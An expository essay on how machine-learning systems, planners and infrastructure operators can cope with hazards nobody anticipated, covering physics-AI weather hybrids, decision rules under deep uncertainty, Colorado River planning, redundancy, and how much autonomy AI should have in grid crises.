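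Choosing a method by its benchmark results is also risky. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared 22 methods meant to stop models relying on misleading features. The best method on one popular benchmark was the second worst on another, and few methods did well across tasks. The paper advises choosing the benchmark most similar to one's own problem. This is sensible for a hospital about to buy a new scanner, which knows what change to expect, but designers can't do it for changes they haven't foreseen.

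Invariance therefore seems most useful for new combinations, such as a bird in a street, when past environments have already shown which relations are unstable. It could also help with a hazard nobody has imagined if that hazard leaves the mechanism behind the prediction intact, but past data can't show whether it will.

### Physics hybrids and manufactured storms

In some fields, people already know which relations will hold, and can write them into the model. NeuralGCM, a weather model from Google, calculates winds, temperature, air mass and water with a traditional equation solver. A neural network then corrects for processes that the equations leave out or the grid is too coarse to represent, so that

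change in the weather = known equations + learned correction.

The equations will still apply in a storm stronger than any on record, but the correction may not, because developers fitted it to past weather. A hybrid is therefore a good candidate for predicting gray swans in physics and engineering, where the equations are reliable. It is much less useful for a bank run, because no equation describes how depositors will behave in a new kind of panic.

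Hybrids can also produce the extremes that the record lacks. Hakim and Agrawal used NeuralGCM to turn Hurricane Fiona into a storm like Sandy. The computer ran a two-day forecast, measured how far the result fell short of a chosen target, and worked backwards to find which small changes in the starting weather would bring it closer. It repeated this 1,000 times, minimising

J = (forecast − target)² + penalty for changing the starting weather + penalty for sudden jumps in the first hour.

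The unaltered forecast ended with a central pressure of 976 hectopascals and the altered one with 919, compared with 940 for Sandy. Most of the effect came from changes outside the hurricane, which made it merge with a trough of cold air. Altering only the hurricane barely changed the outcome. None of 1,000 forecasts with random changes of similar size produced a storm close to the one in the altered forecast, so a random search would probably have missed it.

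For the same reason, the method does not show how likely such a storm is. The storm's strength also depends on how heavily the researchers penalise changes to the starting weather. The pressure was about 940 hectopascals with a penalty five times as large, and 896 with none. To check plausibility, they compared the trough with Virginia's weather-balloon records, which go back to the early 1960s, and found it was about as cold as the coldest readings for that time of year. A bigger weakness is that the model's grid is too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane. Its ordinary forecast put Fiona's pressure at 985 to 990 hectopascals for most of the period, when the real storm was at 930 to 935.

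Hakim and Agrawal suggest using such storms as training data. This might well help, since AI weather models trained without strong cyclones could not forecast them. But a model trained on simulated storms will also learn the simulator's mistakes, and testing it on more storms from the same simulator would not reveal them.

In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) describe a way to estimate the probability of extreme weather. They ran 400 simulations of a summer with a fairly simple physics-based climate model. At intervals, a fast AI model forecast which simulations were heading for a heatwave. The method copied those and stopped some of the others, adjusting their weights so that if one simulation became two, each counted half as much. It gave accurate estimates for heatwaves that occur once in 50,000 years. Without the copying,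 400 simulations gave accurate estimates only for heatwaves that occur at least once in about 50 years.

The AI model could not do this by itself. Its estimates were wrong even for heatwaves that occur every few decades, but it ranked simulations well enough to guide the physics simulations. An older method, which copied whichever simulations were hottest at the time, found no heatwaves stronger than those that occur about once in 100 years, which falsely suggested an upper limit on their strength. All these probabilities describe the simulated climate, and Lancelin and colleagues did not test how closely it matches the real one. Simulated extremes can extend a short record, but only with events the simulator can produce.

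### Does scale make the unfamiliar familiar?

Many developers would propose a simpler method, training on far more varied data. A night photograph is unfamiliar to a model trained on daytime pictures, but not to one trained on much of the internet. If the data are broad enough, almost any new situation will resemble an example in them or at least combine elements of several. Robustness would then come mainly from scale, and special training methods would matter little.

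Some evidence suggests that robustness depends much more on how closely new inputs resemble the pretraining data than on the training method used afterwards. *Preserving Domain Generalization in Fine-Tuning via Joint Parameter Selection* (2025) describes models pretrained on huge numbers of captioned images as among the most widely used and effective starting points for vision tasks, because they generalise so well. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) compares ways of training a classifier on top of a fixed, pretrained image network. With plain training, accuracy on the PACS benchmark was 93.2 per cent for photographs, which resemble the pretraining images, 66.0 for paintings, 51.8 for cartoons and 37.6 for sketches. The paper's own causal method improved the average by only about two points, compared with the gap of more than 50 points between photographs and sketches.

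The same numbers show a weakness in the argument, since training on a large collection of images helped little with a style that was mostly absent from it. Neither study varied the breadth of pretraining while holding everything else constant, so neither measures how much breadth improves robustness.

Recent AI proofs in mathematics are stronger evidence that these systems can go beyond their data. However, mathematics has fixed rules, and a proof checker can reject every wrong step before anyone relies on the result. In a new emergency, the rules may have changed, and people may discover that an answer is wrong only from the harm it causes.

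*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes the more theoretical argument that unknown unknowns are already in a language model as very rare events. The model assigns a probability to every possible sequence of words, including descriptions of hazards that nobody has thought of. This avoids the engineer's difficulty of starting from zero, because every sentence about a cyberattack has a probability above zero.

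But the model's probability for a sentence depends on how likely people are to write it, and people may write often about an improbable danger and overlook a probable one. Being able to express a possibility is also different from preparing for it. The conservationist could have written "the moth will eat native plants" at any time, but the sentence would not have helped until somebody took the idea seriously. The same paper also rejects the view that larger models will make research on uncertainty unnecessary.

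Lehman and colleagues accept most of the case for scale. They think the success of large language models shows that much behaviour is a kind of interpolation between examples, at a high level of abstraction, and that this is enough for many everyday situations. Their doubt is about tasks that the training data barely covers. Their examples, from January 2025, included invented references and the ARC puzzles, which require a new skill for each puzzle. They noted that the failures of current models kept changing, and by then an OpenAI model had already scored highly on ARC.

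A list of failures is therefore weak evidence against scale, because the next model may not share them. Scale probably helps most with new combinations of familiar things and with gray swans that have happened somewhere else. It can also supply general knowledge to reason with once a kind of hazard that nobody has conceived appears. Lehman and colleagues' main argument does not depend on any particular failure.

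### The closed world of machine learning

Their argument is that the mathematics of the field describes a closed world, in which nothing fundamentally new can happen. They concentrate on reinforcement learning, in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to collect rewards. In the standard theory, the agent's environment has fixed rules that determine what each action leads to and how much reward it earns. The agent learns to maximise the expected value of

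G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after that, and so on, and the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away is multiplied by about 0.00004. A disaster 10,000 times as large as an ordinary reward then counts for less than half of one ordinary reward, so the agent has almost no reason to avoid it. Raising γ extends the horizon but makes learning slower and less stable. Some methods maximise average reward instead, but these often assume that the agent can recover from any mistake.

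Lehman and colleagues list other assumptions of this kind. The theory usually assumes that the agent will work in a world identical to the one it trained in. It also divides experience into separate episodes, so a robot that wears out its motors to finish each task slightly faster is not penalised for the wear in the next episode. Many algorithms mix old and new experience, which prevents the agent from learning how its mistakes have changed over time. Each simplification is convenient and often harmless, but together they describe a world without unknown unknowns. Strong optimisation can make an agent depend on features of that world that the real one lacks.

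Researchers have relaxed many of these assumptions. In meta-learning, for instance, an agent trains on a family of tasks so that it can adapt quickly to another task from the same family. Lehman and colleagues reply that somebody still has to specify the family. An agent that has practised every skill the family requires only has to recognise which task it is facing, without having to learn how to handle something new.

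*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) shows what a formal treatment of Knightian uncertainty can and cannot cover. An agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines, whose chances of paying out can change unpredictably at every step. It is given only the range of each chance, which is 0.3 to 0.7 for the first machine and 0.4 to 0.8 for the second. Since 0.4 is better than 0.3, it plays the second machine, and it keeps doing so even if the first pays out more often for a long time. This is the right choice for an agent that maximizes its worst-case result, because the first machine's chance could still fall to 0.3. But the designer supplied the machines and both ranges, and the theory does not cover a chance below 0.3 or a machine that injures the player.

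Lehman and colleagues call the usual approach "anticipate-and-train". Developers collect varied problems, add others they expect, train one model on all of them, and release it into a changing world. When it fails on something new, they add that problem to the collection and train again. All four approaches above fit this pattern to some degree, since the designer chooses a distance, a set of environments, a simulator or a body of data before the hazard appears.

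### Evolution's alternative

Lehman and colleagues give biological evolution, which has no theory of risk and no foresight, as a contrasting example. In the 1980s, zebra mussels from Europe reached the North American Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks. The mussels had never lived in such an environment, yet they spread rapidly and clogged water pipes. The researchers compare this with taking a self-driving car trained only in the United States and using it in Britain without further training, which seemed very ambitious when they wrote.

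They attribute evolution's robustness to four factors:

- Lineages have to persist through whatever happens, with no time limit, so the fragile ones tend to disappear.
- Living things keep diversifying, and each new form amounts to a different bet on what the future will be like.
- Each organism is part of the environment of others, so a new adaptation in one species tests the rest in ways they have not experienced.
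- Evolution can change any part of an organism, including the way it learns.

They call this "diversify-and-filter". It often produces a crude but general rule, such as mice's fear of open spaces, which also protects a mouse from predators its ancestors never met. Diversify-and-filter is the only approach in this section that doesn't require anyone to describe the hazard beforehand, even in outline, so it seems most likely to help with hazards nobody has thought of.

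The suggestions for machine learning are less developed. Lehman and colleagues propose training many different solutions to everyday problems and discarding those that fail on unusual ones, or ordering training data by date so that competing models have to survive later events. They also recommend research on artificial life, in which simulated creatures compete and evolve, but they knew of no study that had tested these simulations for robustness to the unknown. Ordinary evolutionary algorithms would not serve the same purpose, because their populations usually converge quickly on one type of solution.

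The closest working method may be the one in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022), which addresses underspecification. A network learns several classifiers that all fit the training data but are encouraged to give unrelated answers on new, unlabelled photographs. In the example of the birds and cars, one classifier might go by shape and another by background. A single labelled picture of a bird in a street would then show which to keep. In tests where the misleading feature matched the label perfectly, this method did better with four labels from the new conditions than two ordinary methods did with 128. Because it needs those labels and a sample of the new conditions, its main benefit would be faster recovery after a hazard arrives.

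### Survivors and the dead

Evolution's record looks less impressive when the failures are included. People notice the zebra mussels that clog their pipes, but not the organisms that died in ballast tanks or arrived and failed to breed. Survival can also be luck. Suppose 1,000 equally robust lineages each have an even chance of surviving any shock. After ten shocks, about one will be left, and it will still have only an even chance of surviving the next.

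The filter can still be useful. Suppose instead that 100 of the 1,000 lineages are robust and survive each shock nine times out of ten, while the other 900 survive each one half the time. After ten shocks about 36 will be left, and 35 of those will be robust. Filtering works well if robust lineages exist at the start and surviving the next shock takes the same qualities as surviving the earlier ones. Nothing guarantees the second condition. Lehman and colleagues themselves mention the trilobites, which flourished for over 200 million years and then died out, partly because of better-adapted predators such as early jawed fish.

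The filter is also wasteful. In the favourable example, it destroys 964 of 1,000 lineages, including 65 of the 100 robust ones. Lehman and colleagues observe that evolution as a whole would probably survive even a full-scale nuclear war. That reflects the robustness of life on Earth as a whole, but some species would still die out.

Diversify-and-filter is harder to rely on when a hazard is global, because there may be no second try. Life continued after the trilobites died out because other lineages survived, but people have only one atmosphere and one world economy. If the first failure is a catastrophe, nothing is left to select from. Lehman and colleagues criticise reinforcement learning for assuming that agents can recover from their mistakes, and diversify-and-filter similarly assumes that the system as a whole can recover.

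Whether diversity protects people also depends on how many systems must fail to cause harm. If three forecasting models each miss 10 per cent of dangerous storms, independently, and one correct warning is enough, all three will miss the same storm only once in 1,000 storms. But deploying more kinds of system increases the danger when a single failure could harm everyone. If ten different AI systems each have an independent 1 per cent chance of causing such a disaster, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10 per cent.

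The obvious remedy is to filter models in a simulation or on past events, where failure is harmless. If people choose the test cases, the filter still depends largely on what they anticipate. Testing competing models on past events in chronological order avoids some of this problem, because nobody selected the surprises of 2008 or 2020 to suit the test. Developers would have to make sure that no model had already trained on later events, and they would have very few surprises to test with. By the calculation used earlier for ten hazard cases, a model that survived ten surprises could still have a failure rate of about one in four.

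## How should people decide when they cannot list the hazards?

A system that has survived many surprises can still fail in the next one, so its owners also have to decide how much to protect it. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such choices, but they can lead to different decisions from the same figures, and all the standard ones require a list of what might happen.

### Expected loss, worst loss and regret

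Suppose a coastal town is choosing between three flood policies. Policy A is a sea wall just high enough for the storms the town is used to. Policy B is a slightly higher wall and a general reserve of money, boats and generators. Policy C is an enormous wall. The table gives the town's loss for the year in millions of pounds, including the cost of the policy. In the past, 95 per cent of years were ordinary, 4.9 per cent had a bad storm, and 0.1 per cent had an extreme one.

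| Policy | Ordinary year | Bad storm | Extreme storm | Expected loss | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (tuned to the past) | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1.54 | 100 | 87 |
| B (general buffer) | 4 | 6 | 20 | 4.11 | 20 | 7 |
| C (heavy protection) | 12 | 12 | 13 | 12.00 | 13 | 11 |

Expected loss weights each figure by its past frequency, as ordinary machine-learning training does. For A it is 0.95 × 1 + 0.049 × 10 + 0.001 × 100 = 1.54, the lowest of the three. This result depends on the frequencies staying the same. If extreme storms replaced some of the ordinary years, B would have a lower expected loss than A once extreme storms struck in more than about 3.2 per cent of years.

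The statistician Abraham Wald studied a rule that minimises the largest possible loss, regardless of how often it occurs. Under this rule, the town would choose C, whose worst year costs 13 million. But it would still choose C if the extreme storm came once in a million years. It would then pay 8 million more than under B in almost every year to save 7 million in the year of the storm.

Leonard Savage proposed choosing the policy with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the difference between a policy's loss and the lowest loss available in that scenario. The lowest losses in the three scenarios are 1, 6 and 13, so A's regrets are 0, 4 and 87, B's are 3, 0 and 7, and C's are 11, 6 and 0. The rule therefore favours B, which seems a sensible compromise. Strangely, though, adding an option that the rule rejects can change its choice among the others. Suppose an insurer offers the town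 a policy that would bring its loss to 60 in the first two scenarios and, because of a huge payout, only 1 in the extreme storm. A town following the rule would not buy it, since its largest regret is 59. But adding it to the options raises B's largest regret to 19 and C's to only 12, so the rule now favours C.

Nobody in the town thought of a scenario in which days of rain fall inland, the river rises, and the sea wall traps the water in the streets. The losses in this scenario are 60 for A, 70 for B and 200 for C. Adding it to the list changes the largest losses to 100, 70 and 200, so C goes from the best policy under Wald's rule to the worst, and the rule now selects B. The regrets in the new scenario are 0, 10 and 140, so the regret rule still selects B.

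B does well here because of the numbers chosen. If the losses had been 60, 200 and 70, both rules would have favoured C. Leaving out probabilities removes one source of error, but a worst-case rule still covers only the cases people have listed.

### Robust decision making on the Colorado River

One response is to make the list of hazards very long. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, developed robust decision making, in which analysts search for the conditions that would make a proposed plan fail. In *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, Lempert (2025) says the aim is to improve decisions rather than predictions. RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes the method as a cycle that people repeat until they settle on a plan.

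Seven American states share the Colorado River. In 1922 they divided its water on the assumption that about 18 million acre-feet a year flowed into it (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres). From 2000 to 2024 the average was 12.9 million, according to the Bureau of Reclamation's *Reclamation Publishes Final Environmental Impact Statement for Future Colorado River Operations* (2026). The bureau, which runs the river's largest dams, used robust decision making in a study it completed with the states in 2012:

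1. The participants agreed on their goals, such as keeping the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, above 1,000 feet. They also listed the main uncertainties and the actions available.
2. A computer model simulated the river up to 2060 in 23,508 futures, which combined different flows, demands for water and operating rules.
3. Analysts searched the results for whatever best separated the failures from the successes. The states downstream were in danger if the average flow fell below 15 million acre-feet and an eight-year drought averaged below 13 million.
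4. They tested plans that adapt. Each simulated plan tracked the levels of the two main reservoirs and the flow over the previous five years. When these fell below set values, it started the next measure on its list, such as conservation or desalination.
5. They compared what the plans cost with how often they still failed. The participants could then change the plans and repeat the process.

In futures where the Colorado River was drying, the two most protective plans cost $5.5 to 7.5 billion a year. A plan based on more environmentally friendly measures cost about $5 billion but left Lake Mead critically low more often. Follow-up work found that adaptive plans avoided the worst regrets of either starting every measure at once or changing nothing, but in many futures no plan was enough.

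The Bureau of Reclamation used a related method to assess rules for Colorado River reservoirs that will replace those expiring in 2026. Its draft assessment, *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations DEIS* (2026), combines 400 sequences of river flow with three starting reservoir levels to make 1,200 futures, without giving any of them a probability in advance. A plan's robustness is the share of futures in which it meets a target. One target was to keep the combined storage of Lake Mead and Lake Powell above its historical minimum in at least 90 per cent of years. Continuing current operations met this target in only 29 per cent of futures.

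That 29 per cent depends on which futures the analysts included, so it is not a probability. If they had added 300 very dry futures in which current operations fail, the figure would have dropped to 23 per cent. The bureau therefore also reports which flows lead to failure and leaves readers to judge how likely those flows are. It offers some help with that judgment through a set of 100 sequences built to represent a drying but variable river, about 85 of which contain a decade drier than any in the record.

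This is an advantage over planning from the historical record alone, and it works well for gray swans. But the futures in the main analysis differ only in river flow and starting levels. None of them includes a dam damaged by an earthquake, and running the model more times would not add one.

Analysis also has limited influence on how people use it. By August 2026 both reservoirs had reached record lows (Interior Department, 2026), 14 years after analysts described the conditions that would endanger them. The final assessment, the Bureau of Reclamation's *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations*, warns that in critically dry futures even unprecedented cuts may not stabilise storage.

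### Info-gap theory

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim's info-gap theory starts from a single best estimate and asks how wrong it can be before a plan fails. Let û be the estimate, u the true value and L the largest acceptable loss. The robustness of a plan q is

α̂(q) = the largest α for which loss(q, u) ≤ L whenever u is within α of û.

The planner chooses the plan with the largest robustness, α̂. Suppose a water manager estimates a river's future flow at 15 units but believes anything from 4 to 30 is possible. Plan X works for flows from 12 to 18, so its robustness is 3. Plan Y works everywhere except between 13 and 13.5, where the flow is too low for normal supply but not low enough to trigger the plan's emergency cuts. Y first fails 1.5 units from the estimate, so its robustness is 1.5. Under the theory, the manager therefore chooses X, even though X works for 23 per cent of the possible range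 and Y works for 98 per cent.

The operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich makes this criticism in *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* (2010). The paper shows that the theory's robustness model is a simple case of Wald's worst-case rule, applied to the neighbourhood of the estimate. Under severe uncertainty the estimate is poor, so there is little reason to give priority to values near it. Sniedovich's online *guided tour* likens the difference between local and global robustness to the difference between a local and a global optimum.

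The info-gap search stops at the first failure, so what lies beyond has no effect on the ranking, even though α has no upper limit, as the theory's defenders point out. Sniedovich's criticism therefore seems right for the severe uncertainty that the theory was meant to handle. The calculation is still useful when the estimate is decent and the worry is a moderate error, as when an engineer wants to know how much heavier than expected a lorry can be before a bridge fails. It cannot account for a hazard outside the range of u altogether, such as a poisoned river.

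### The precautionary principle

Precaution does not avoid the need for a list of hazards. Under the modest version that governments adopted in Rio de Janeiro in 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective action against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Stronger versions require whoever proposes a new activity to show that it is safe, which nobody can do for hazards that nobody has thought of.

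The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle forbid every option, because doing nothing carries risks too. Refrigerators show how hard it can be to choose the safer option. In the 1920s they used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which sometimes leaked and poisoned people. Chemists then introduced chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were neither toxic nor flammable. A cautious regulator in 1930 would have welcomed CFCs and might well have banned the older gases. Chemists did not realise until the 1970s that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light.

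The history of CFCs also supports precaution. In September 1987, governments agreed to cut CFCs while scientists were still working out what had caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Waiting for certainty would have meant releasing more CFCs, which stay in the atmosphere for decades.

People have long experience of life without a new technology, so they have some evidence about the dangers of going without it. The unknown hazards of acting and of not acting therefore do not simply cancel out. This argument for caution is weaker when the familiar situation is changing, as with a warming climate or a spreading virus. It is strongest when the new activity could do global and permanent harm. For example, a town can remove a new refrigerant it has tried in one building, but nobody can quickly remove a gas from the atmosphere.

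### Measures that need no list

Some protections work against the effects of a hazard, whatever its cause. The simplest is spare capacity, such as a backup generator, which helps after a storm, a cyberattack or a strike at the power station. Because spare capacity stands idle most of the time, people are tempted to cut it or use it up. Water stored in Lake Powell and Lake Mead has kept farms and cities supplied through 25 years of drought. But water use has exceeded inflow in most years since 2000, according to the Bureau of Reclamation. This helps explain the lakes' record lows in 2026 and leaves less water for unforeseen shortages.

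A backup can take over from a failed system only if the same event does not disable both. The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan had 13 emergency diesel generators. The tsunami of March 2011 disabled 12 of them by flooding them or the equipment they relied on. The remaining generator stood higher and used air cooling instead of seawater, and it kept two of the plant's six reactors safe.

A little arithmetic shows why different designs matter more than additional copies. Suppose each generator has a 1 per cent chance of failing when needed, and 5 per cent of those failures have a cause that disables every generator at once. The chance that two generators both fail is about

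0.05 × 0.01 + (0.95 × 0.01)² = 0.00059.

A third copy lowers the chance that all the copies fail only to 0.00050, because the shared cause remains. If all failures were independent, the third copy would have reduced that chance from one in 10,000 to one in a million. Using different designs makes shared failures less likely, but the owner then has to buy more kinds of spare parts and train staff on more kinds of machines.

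AI models that learned from the same data can fail together, like generators in the same basement. Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *Position*, lists reliance on the same models and datasets among the ways a local failure can cascade. The three AI weather models that tended to make mistakes on the same records are a mild example. If three models each miss 10 per cent of dangerous storms independently, all three will miss the same storm only once in 1,000 storms, but if half of the misses are common to all three, the figure rises to about one in 20. Buying from three companies therefore does not help much if all three trained their models on the same archive. A physics-based model or a person with a thermometer may be a better backup, even if less accurate on average.

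Owners can also limit how far a failure spreads. When the electricity grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed on 28 April 2025, the lines to France disconnected automatically. Tens of millions of people lost power, but the blackout barely reached the rest of Europe. Such a barrier also blocks outside help, since a disconnected grid cannot import electricity. A badly placed barrier can cause the problem it was meant to contain. In January 2016 China's stock exchanges began to stop trading for the day whenever prices had fallen by 7 per cent. Investors rushed to sell before the stop, trading ended early on two of the first four days, and regulators abandoned the rule.

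Reversibility lets people change their minds after a hazard appears. Australia's prickly pear moth turned out well, but the cane toads that officials released in Queensland in 1935 to eat beetles did not, and nobody has been able to recall them. Keeping a way back usually costs something. Suppose a technology will earn 10 if all goes well and lose 100 if it has an unforeseen effect, while a version that people can switch off will earn 8 or lose 10. With q as the chance of the unforeseen effect, the second version is better on average when

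8(1 − q) − 10q > 10(1 − q) − 100q,

which means when q is above about 2.2 per cent. Someone still has to judge q, with all the difficulty of giving a probability to the unconceived, but does not have to know what the effect will be. The new Colorado River framework uses a form of reversibility. Instead of fixing the rules until 2036, the government expects to reissue them about every two years, within limits such as an annual release from Lake Powell of 5 to 12 million acre-feet. The cost falls on farmers and cities, who have less certainty when they plan further ahead.

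Finally, people can try to find and fix errors quickly, as Deutsch also recommends for a society that cannot foresee its problems. In an epidemic growing exponentially at a rate of 0.2 per day, acting a week earlier means facing about a quarter as many cases (e^1.4 ≈ 4). Constant monitoring costs money and produces false alarms, and finding an error does not always undo the damage. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed, and many needed repair by hand. Sending the update to a small share of customers first would have limited the damage, but the other customers would have waited a little longer for new protection.

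Each of these measures can work against many hazards that its designers never considered, but none covers everything. Reserve generators are no use against a new virus, and being able to reverse a policy does not help if the harm is complete before anyone notices. A town with little idea of what is coming therefore has reason to use some of each measure instead of building one enormous wall.

### How much autonomy should AI have in a crisis?

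Power companies and other operators of essential services now face this choice with AI. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky argue in *Load-Bearing* (2026) that the core functions of American infrastructure are coming to depend on AI faster than operators can guard against the risks. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) describes a shift in power systems from models that forecast demand to agents that can interpret a request, run other software and coordinate the steps to restore power.

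Governments have begun to give advice. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the American cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight other government bodies, covers AI in systems that control physical equipment. The risks it lists include models that drift over time and safety processes that are bypassed. The European Union's AI Act permits fully automated operation of essential services but requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems.

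Sharma and Pursiainen offer a more detailed proposal, with four ways to divide control between people and machines.

| Arrangement | What people do | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | Set safety limits beforehand | Balancing a power grid within milliseconds |
| Human on the loop | Supervise, and take over if necessary | Maintenance and steady operation |
| Human in the loop | Approve each high-impact action | Restoring or reconfiguring a service |
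| Human in command | Set the goals and limits within which AI may act | Large failures and unexpected crises |

They expect operators to switch between these arrangements as conditions change, and to allow more autonomy only where people can monitor a system, interrupt it and regain control in time. This is sensible but incomplete. A person or detector must first recognise that the situation has become a crisis, and detectors of unfamiliar conditions are unreliable. The proposal also assigns new situations to people and very fast ones to machines, so a crisis that is both, such as an unfamiliar cascade, falls under two rows of the table with conflicting assignments.

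For that case, the best available answer is a simple automatic rule that does not depend on a diagnosis. Britain's grid has one. On 9 August 2019, after a lightning strike, two power stations and many small generators disconnected almost together. The grid lost nearly 1,900 megawatts, but its operator held only about 1,000 in reserve. As the frequency of the current fell, relays cut off about a million customers, which saved the rest of the network, and engineers restored supply within 45 minutes. The relays responded to the frequency alone, so they would have done the same after a cyberattack. (Reversibility was less good on the railways. Some trains shut themselves down and would not restart until a technician arrived, and passengers waited for hours.)

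Grid operators already plan for bad conditions instead of typical days, and *Assured autonomy* (2025) proposes fitting AI into this practice. An AI's recommendations would have to stay within the grid's security limits. Operators would also define fallbacks in advance, ranging from a more cautious choice of which power stations run, through automatic protection, to deliberate cuts in supply. This design would be somewhat less efficient, because the limits would sometimes block an action that would have worked. It would also protect only against failures that show up in the quantities operators measure.

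AI outside the control room needs similar limits. *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators* (2026) tests household AI agents in simulated power cuts and finds them able but erratic. Erratic behaviour matters less when the errors are independent. If a million homes each have a 1 per cent chance of wrongly switching on a 2-kilowatt heater, the extra demand will be close to 20 megawatts. If all the agents run the same model and make that mistake in the same minute, the extra demand will be 2,000 megawatts, more than Britain lost in 2019. A random delay before each home reconnects would spread out the demand, even if nobody knew why the agents had made the mistake.

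### When can people take over?

Many plans for AI in infrastructure rely on a person to step in when other safeguards fail. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI agents make it harder for people to intervene before a failure causes harm, and that current techniques do not reduce failures enough for many high-stakes uses. *SoK* (2026), a review of AI security in critical infrastructure, warns that people nominally in charge may lack effective control during an incident because a system can act faster than they can check it.

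Time is the first constraint. A human fallback can work only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until serious harm.

Spare capacity is valuable partly because it gives people time to respond when something fails. A power grid can collapse within seconds of a fault, so nobody can balance it by hand. But if a town's water tank holds twelve hours' supply and the AI that runs the pumps fails, someone has time to drive out and open the valves. A company that uses AI to run with smaller tanks may save money every year without noticing that its staff no longer have time to take over if the AI fails.

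There must also be enough operators to answer the AI's requests, as Waymo's backlog during the San Francisco power cut showed. Six operators who each need five minutes per request can handle 72 an hour, so if a storm produces 500 requests in the first hour, the last one will wait almost six hours. Sharma and Pursiainen add that stress and too much information impair judgment, so the operators will probably perform worse than usual at the same time as the AI does. Asking a person to approve every action can then be more dangerous than letting the system carry out the harmless ones.

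The operators also need information and controls that do not depend on the failed system. A supervisor who sees the network only through the same AI's summary cannot tell whether the summary is wrong. Separate gauges and manual switches are expensive to maintain and seem redundant while the system is working.

A human fallback can succeed against an attack that staff have never faced, as it did in Ukraine. On 23 December 2015, hackers took over the control systems of three electricity distributors and cut off about 225,000 customers. Staff drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand, and restored power within about six hours. They could do this because the switches still worked manually, the damage did not grow while they drove, and they knew how to run the network without computers. Staff may lose that knowledge where AI does the work every day. Digital Watch's *NSA warns AI poses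 new risks for operational technology* reports that the 2025 guidance warns of this loss of skills. Regular days of manual operation would maintain the skills, though each would reduce efficiency somewhat and carry a small risk.
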